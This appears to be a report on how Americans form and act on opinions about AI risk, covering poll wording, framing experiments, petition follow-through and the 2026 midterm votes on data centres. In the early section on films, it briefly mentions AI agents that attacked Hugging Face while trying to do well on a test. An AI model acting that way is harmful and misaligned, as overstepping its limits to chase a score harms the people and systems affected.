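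The same films also give people an easy reason to dismiss a warning. Someone who hears about machines escaping control may recognise the plot and conclude that the speaker got the idea from Hollywood. The resemblance doesn't show whether the warning is right, because writers imagine both possible and impossible things. It may help if the speaker admits that the danger sounds like a film before the audience raises the objection. The real incident then gives listeners a reason not to treat the danger as fiction.

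Engagious introduced the admission and the incident in the same script, so its tests can't show whether the admission helped. The admission alone might only remind people of killer robots. In the experiment by Bingaman and colleagues, pictures of menacing film robots did not affect support for AI, so such images may have little effect without an argument.

Films can also teach people to look for the wrong danger. Killer robots in films usually hate or fear humans, whereas the agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to do well on a test. Film heroes tend to win, which makes a permanent loss of control harder to imagine.

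A familiar picture of the danger does not give people a way to act on it. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told Ortutay and Sanders that people relate to *The Terminator*, but his main worry was losing his job to self-driving trucks. He said of AI, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it". In Witte's terms, he sees a threat but feels no efficacy.

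## Question wording, counterarguments and action

Most Americans told pollsters in September 2026 that they wanted AI companies to slow down. The size of such a majority depends on the alternatives the pollster offers, and it may shrink once people hear counterarguments. Few of those who favour caution in a survey then act on that view.

### One ban, two results

The effect of the alternatives offered is clearest in the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a survey of 1,007 likely American voters on 10 and 11 June. Most of its policy questions made people choose between two options. One option was a temporary ban on AI systems more powerful than today's until research proved them safe.

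| Policy | Alternative | Chose the policy | Chose the alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary ban on stronger AI | No regulation | 63% | 17% |
| Temporary ban on stronger AI | Mandatory safety standards | 21% | 66% |
| Mandatory safety standards | No regulation | 78% | 8% |
| Ban on local data centres | Data centres with no AI-specific rules | 57% | 21% |
| Ban on local data centres | Data centres with AI guardrails | 38% | 47% |

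A journalist could cite the same survey to report that either 63% or 21% of voters want to halt stronger AI. The voters are being consistent, because someone who likes standards best, a ban second and no regulation least will choose the ban in one question and reject it in the other. If the same people answered both questions, at least 29% of voters did this.

A third question shows how much the format matters. When the institute asked people to agree or disagree that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control over it, 82% agreed. Only 21% chose a similar policy, a ban on anything stronger than today's systems, when the alternative was standards. The ban would start sooner, which may explain part of the gap. But the agree-or-disagree question also offered no alternative policy, and people tend to agree with a statement that sounds sensible.

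The institute asked about federal oversight in eight ways. Support was lowest, at 59%, for testing the most capable models for national-security risks, and highest, at 78%, when people chose between mandatory standards and no regulation. Opposition never exceeded 24%. The wording therefore changed support by up to 19 points, but a majority supported oversight in all eight versions.

The AI Policy Institute campaigns for caution about AI, and some of its wording made caution easy to choose. The standards option mentioned preventing AI from helping people make biological weapons or escaping human control, while the no-regulation option made users responsible for anything illegal. A voter new to the subject would have had little reason to choose no regulation. The institute says it paired each policy with its strongest objection, but an opponent of regulation would probably have written a better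 one, such as that costly rules protect the biggest companies from competitors.

The respondents came from online panels that people choose to join. The stated margin of error, 4.2 points, accounts only for chance, not for any difference between people who join such panels and people who don't. In 2023 the institute had YouGov repeat some of its questions, and the answers were similar. This is reassuring about the panel, but it doesn't show whether the wording affected the answers, because both surveys used the same wording.

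Democrats and Republicans gave similar answers. Mandatory standards were chosen over no regulation by 82% of Democrats and 77% of Republicans, and 88% and 83% wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems. The widest gap, 11 points, was on export controls, which more Republicans supported. The institute's claim that 72% of Democrats and 76% of Republicans accept a local data centre with guardrails needs correcting. Those figures must come from a question whose alternative was a data centre without rules, because only 47% of all voters chose guardrails over a ban.

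### Hearing both sides, together or weeks apart

A forced-choice question presents both sides together, in a sentence or two each. In a political campaign, people hear one side's argument many times, or hear the other side's reply a month later.

*Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies* (Chong and Druckman, 2007) tested competing frames on limits to urban growth and on an extremist group's right to hold a rally. Competition changed the frames' influence but did not eliminate it. A frame's quality mattered more than how often people heard it, and repetition could not make up for a weak argument.

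In a second paper, *Dynamic Public Opinion* (2010), the same two researchers varied the timing of opposing messages. The messages cancelled each other out when people received them together. When days or weeks separated them, most people gave more weight to the latest one because the effect of the first had faded. But people who thought carefully about the first message kept the opinion they had formed.

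Chong and Druckman's weighted-sum model of attitudes can illustrate how the timing of arguments affects opinion. Suppose a voter rates fast AI development +5 for medicine and −6 for safety. If she hears a speech about accidents and a speech about cures on the same evening, she might weight the two considerations equally, which gives 2.5 − 3 = −0.5, a slight leaning towards caution. If she hears the same speech about accidents in September and the one about cures the day before an election, her weights might be 0.7 for medicine and 0.3 for safety, which gives 3.5 − 1.8 = +1.7, so she would favour fast development.

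Most of the experiments on AI messages measured people's opinions minutes after they read a single text, without showing them any counterarguments. The results are therefore closer to a message's maximum effect than to its effect in a real campaign.

Facts may not protect a message from this competition. In *Framing, Motivated Reasoning, and Opinions about Emergent Technologies* (2011), Druckman and Bolsen studied opinions about genetically modified food and carbon nanotubes, which are microscopic cylinders of carbon with possible uses in energy. Some participants read arguments that included scientific facts, and others read arguments without them. The facts added little to the arguments' power and had no more influence than background factors such as people's values. Once people had formed a clear opinion, they also interpreted new facts in a way that supported it.

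A warning about AI that reaches people before they have a clear view may meet less resistance and may affect how they interpret what they hear next. But if it leaves only a faint impression, the next speaker can undo its effect.

One defence is to tell people in advance what the other side will do. In *Counteracting the Politicization of Science*, Bolsen and Druckman (2015) ran survey experiments on nanotubes and fracking with nationally representative American samples. They warned some participants that people would try to politicise the science. The warning weakened the effect of later politicisation and made information about scientific agreement more persuasive. Campaigners for caution about AI could use similar warnings, for instance by telling an audience that companies will say safety rules would let China win. The finding about scientific agreement is less useful to them, because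 researchers do not agree on how likely an AI catastrophe is.

### New reasons for an old climate policy

Bernauer and McGrath (2016), in *Simple re-framing unlikely to boost public support for climate policy*, tested whether a new reason for the same policy wins new supporters. They ran two American experiments with 1,664 people in total. Participants read a text that justified cutting greenhouse gases in one of four ways: it would reduce the risks of climate change, create jobs and new technology, strengthen communities, or protect people's health.

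The three newer justifications did no better than the usual one about climate risk at raising support for government policy or people's willingness to act themselves. They did not win over people who doubted that climate change was serious. In the first experiment, the estimated effects on this group's policy support were negative, though not statistically significant. Bernauer and McGrath had copied parts of their wording from an earlier study by Bain and colleagues, which had found that such reframing worked on sceptics.

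They suggest that people had already heard so many claims about climate change that one more paragraph made no difference. They also think that failed experiments of this kind often go unpublished, which would make framing look more powerful than it is. Their own study could have missed a small effect. Even pooling the two experiments and assuming four equal groups gives only about 416 readers per text, enough to detect a difference of about 0.2 standard deviations but not 0.1.

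This result may not conflict with Feinberg and Willer's success with moral reframing, because they matched each argument to the values of the policy's opponents, whereas jobs, health and community are benefits anybody might like. A campaigner who replaces "AI could kill everyone" with "AI rules would be good for the economy" is doing something closer to what failed for climate policy.

Bernauer and McGrath expect reframing to work best on people who know little about a subject or have mixed feelings about it. On advanced AI, that described most people much better in 2022 than in late 2026, after months of warnings and headlines. Earlier experiments on AI messages may therefore overstate the effect the same texts would have now.

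Bernauer and McGrath also found that people were more willing to support government action than to act themselves. A considerable share of those who doubted that climate change was serious still supported climate policy, but they overwhelmingly rejected personal involvement. Many of those who thought it was serious also seemed to prefer a passive role.

### Three stories about AI and jobs

The largest test of competing stories about AI is Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*. In October and early November 2024 they surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy, having registered their plan in advance. Participants were randomly assigned to read nothing or to read one of three statements by an invented politician:

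- **Optimistic:** AI and automation will raise productivity and create jobs, so the government should promote them.
- **Pessimistic:** they will destroy jobs and worsen working conditions, so the government should protect workers.
- **Balanced:** the future is uncertain, so the government should do both.

All participants then said whether politicians should intervene, gave reasons, and chose whether to sign one of three petitions that matched the statements. The table shows differences from the control group in percentage points. The asterisk marks a difference that was not statistically significant.

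| Statement | Politicians should intervene | Gave job losses as a reason | Willing to sign a petition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −2.9 | −3.0 |
| Balanced | +4.0 | +5.5 | −3.5 |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | +12.1 | +0.8* |

In the control group, 64% wanted politicians to intervene and 45% were willing to sign something. The pessimistic statement increased demand for government action but did not noticeably increase willingness to sign. The balanced statement also increased demand for action, but it lowered willingness to sign.

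Battiston and colleagues conclude that politicising AI reduces mobilisation. Their data support a narrower claim, since only the optimistic and balanced statements reduced it. That fall was statistically significant only in the United States, and the differences between countries were not significant. Fatigue may also have contributed, because everyone who read a statement had to answer questions about it correctly before continuing, and the control group did not. If this extra work made people about three points less willing to sign, the optimistic and balanced statements had almost no effect of their own, and the pessimistic one made people more willing. A control group that read and answered questions about something unrelated would have shown whether the extra work had this effect.

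The statements mostly changed the views of people who had initially leaned the other way. The pessimistic statement, for example, raised concern about job losses mainly among optimists. Kahan and colleagues found the opposite for nanotechnology, where the same balanced information made people with different values disagree more. Battiston and colleagues found no significant difference in their results by political ideology.

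About two months later, 2,991 of the participants answered again, and the effects on policy views had disappeared. With roughly 750 people per group, the follow-up would probably have detected the pessimistic statement's effect if it had persisted at full strength, but could easily have missed it at half strength. A lot had also happened in between, including Donald Trump's election and the collapse of the German government.

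### From saying yes to signing

At the end of the survey, participants received a Change.org link to the petition they had chosen. Almost 43% of the whole sample had said they would sign, and about 3% did, or roughly one in 14 of those who had said yes.

The balanced petition received 52% of the real signatures, the pessimistic one 36% and the optimistic one 12%. Among people in the control group who had said they would sign a petition, about 27% had chosen the optimistic one, so people who favored it were apparently less likely to follow through.

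Battiston and colleagues could not trace signatures back to the statement each signer had read, so nobody knows which statement produced more real signatures. Their results on mobilisation cover only what people said they would do. If one in 14 willing people signs, regardless of which statement they read, a fall of three percentage points in willingness would mean about two fewer signatures per thousand readers. But the statements could also have changed the share of willing people who actually signed, which the experiment could not measure.

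The researchers calculate that 3% of the American population would amount to 6.8 million signatures. That figure assumes everyone would first complete a long survey about AI and then receive a link.

### Why agreement so rarely becomes action

Survey respondents can support an off switch, a licensing law and an international treaty without giving up any money or time, and without deciding which matters most. They can also be generous when describing their own activity. In Battiston and colleagues' follow-up, about half of respondents said they had become politically active on AI or would do so in future, but for most of them this meant talking to family, friends and colleagues.

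People also care about some other subjects more than AI. A voter who prefers mandatory standards to no regulation may never contact a politician about it because she spends her one free evening on her child's school. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 74% of respondents expected AI to become a more important political issue, but a person can expect this without giving AI more of her own attention.

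Even people who are worried about AI and have time to act may not know what to do. For years political parties gave them little to vote for. Battiston and colleagues examined Facebook posts by leading politicians since 2020 and the main parties' latest national programmes in all three countries, and found little about AI or automation. They think parties avoid the subject because public opinion is moderate and nobody knows who will win or lose from the technology.

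A specific request can make a large difference, as Hackenburg and colleagues found when their chatbot asked people to sign real petitions. The petitions were about other subjects, so they compare only loosely with Battiston and colleagues' study. But the chatbot asked people to act, while the politician in Battiston and colleagues' study described a problem and promised to deal with it. A promise that the government will deal with a problem might even give people a reason to leave it to the government.

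### What voters did in November 2026

In the midterm elections of 3 November, some Americans could act by voting on local measures about data centres, the buildings full of computers that run AI. Lundry (2026), in *Data Center Doldrums*, tracked 47 such measures in ten states. The side that wanted restrictions won 46, with about 73% of some 260,000 votes. Mills (2026), in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, cites a separate count in which that side won all but one of 41 contests. Mills also cites a law professor who saw little difference between Democratic and Republican voters in the places that passed restrictions.

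Wording seems to have mattered here too. Restrictions won an average of 76% in the 38 measures that used the words "data center" and 64% in the nine that did not. Much of this gap comes from Harwood, a small town in North Dakota where only 430 people voted and about three-quarters of them opposed requiring outside review of large industrial projects. The other eight measures averaged about 69%, which narrows the gap from 12 points to seven. The places also differed in other ways, so wording may not explain the remaining gap.

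Voters could only accept or reject each measure. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, support for banning local data centres fell by 19 points when people could choose a data centre with guardrails instead. Some people who voted for restrictions in November might have accepted that compromise if it had been on the ballot.

It is harder to establish whether AI influenced which candidates people voted for, and the polls seem to contradict each other. Brent Buchanan, a Republican pollster quoted by Mills, found that AI came last among the factors driving people's votes, at 1%. According to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026), data centres were a major factor for over half of voters.

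An issue can matter a great deal to voters without being their main concern. A voter who cares most about prices, then health care, then the data centre planned near her house would name prices if a pollster asked for the one thing that decided her vote, but she could also call data centres a major factor. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) describes data centres as "a top issue" for a majority, which is easy to misread as the top issue. CBS News notes that they were not the most crucial issue, and Knox (2026) reports in *Exit polls of 2026 voters find Democrats had edge on almost all issues* that voters in NBC's exit polls were most concerned with economics. Economic concerns and concerns about data centres also overlap, since people blame data centres for higher electricity bills. Lundry calls 2026 an affordability election in which data centres were the part voters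 could see.

Several Democrats did well after opposing data centres. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) cites new Democratic governors in Texas, Ohio and Georgia who had taken a hard line, and Talking Points Memo ran the headline *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026). In CBS News' exit polls, most people who opposed having a data centre nearby voted Democratic.

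However, this doesn't show that the issue changed their votes, because many of them would have voted Democratic anyway. Most Republicans also opposed a data centre in their area but still voted mainly for Republicans. The election therefore can't confirm the claim by Toscano and Stone's participants that candidates' positions on AI would sway votes.

The results provide even less evidence about fear of catastrophe. Voters complained about electricity bills, water and the environment, and people in Buchanan's focus groups called data centres "soulless" buildings where nobody works. Broader unease about AI may have added to the opposition, as the law professor quoted by Mills believes. Researchers could test his view by describing the same building, with the same use of power and water, to some people as an AI data centre and to others as a factory. If many more people rejected the data centre,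 its local effects could not fully explain the opposition.

### The industry's reply

AI companies and investors funded a political response. Leading the Future, a political network backed by Silicon Valley investors and an OpenAI co-founder, announced about $100 million in funding when it launched in August 2025. Groups linked to it supported candidates from both parties. Chow (2026) reports in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that such groups struggled to turn their spending into victories.

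That record is poor evidence about whether the industry's arguments persuade people. Political groups may spend most on close races, which they will often lose, and an advertisement paid for by AI investors doesn't have to mention AI. A candidate can also lose for reasons that advertising could not overcome.

Buchanan's focus groups heard a common industry argument, that data centres power services people enjoy, such as satellite navigation and Netflix. Some participants replied that those services already worked fine, so they saw no need for more data centres. An argument about future benefits, such as new medicines, might have been more persuasive.

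Battiston and colleagues' optimistic statement more closely matches that argument, although it came from an invented politician and no company paid for it. Reading it once made people 8.3 points more likely to give pro-market reasons for their views on AI policy, and slightly less likely to want politicians to intervene. It also reduced willingness to sign the pessimistic petition by 2.3 points, but did not increase willingness to sign the optimistic one. That would be enough for a company that wants to avoid regulation, because discouraging worried people from acting matters more to it than mobilizing supporters.

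A proper test would randomly assign voters to see a real industry advertisement, a real advertisement for safety rules, both or neither. Among voters who see both, it would vary the order and, for some, leave two weeks between the advertisements. A month later, the researchers could offer everyone a ready-made letter to their senator and count how many send it.
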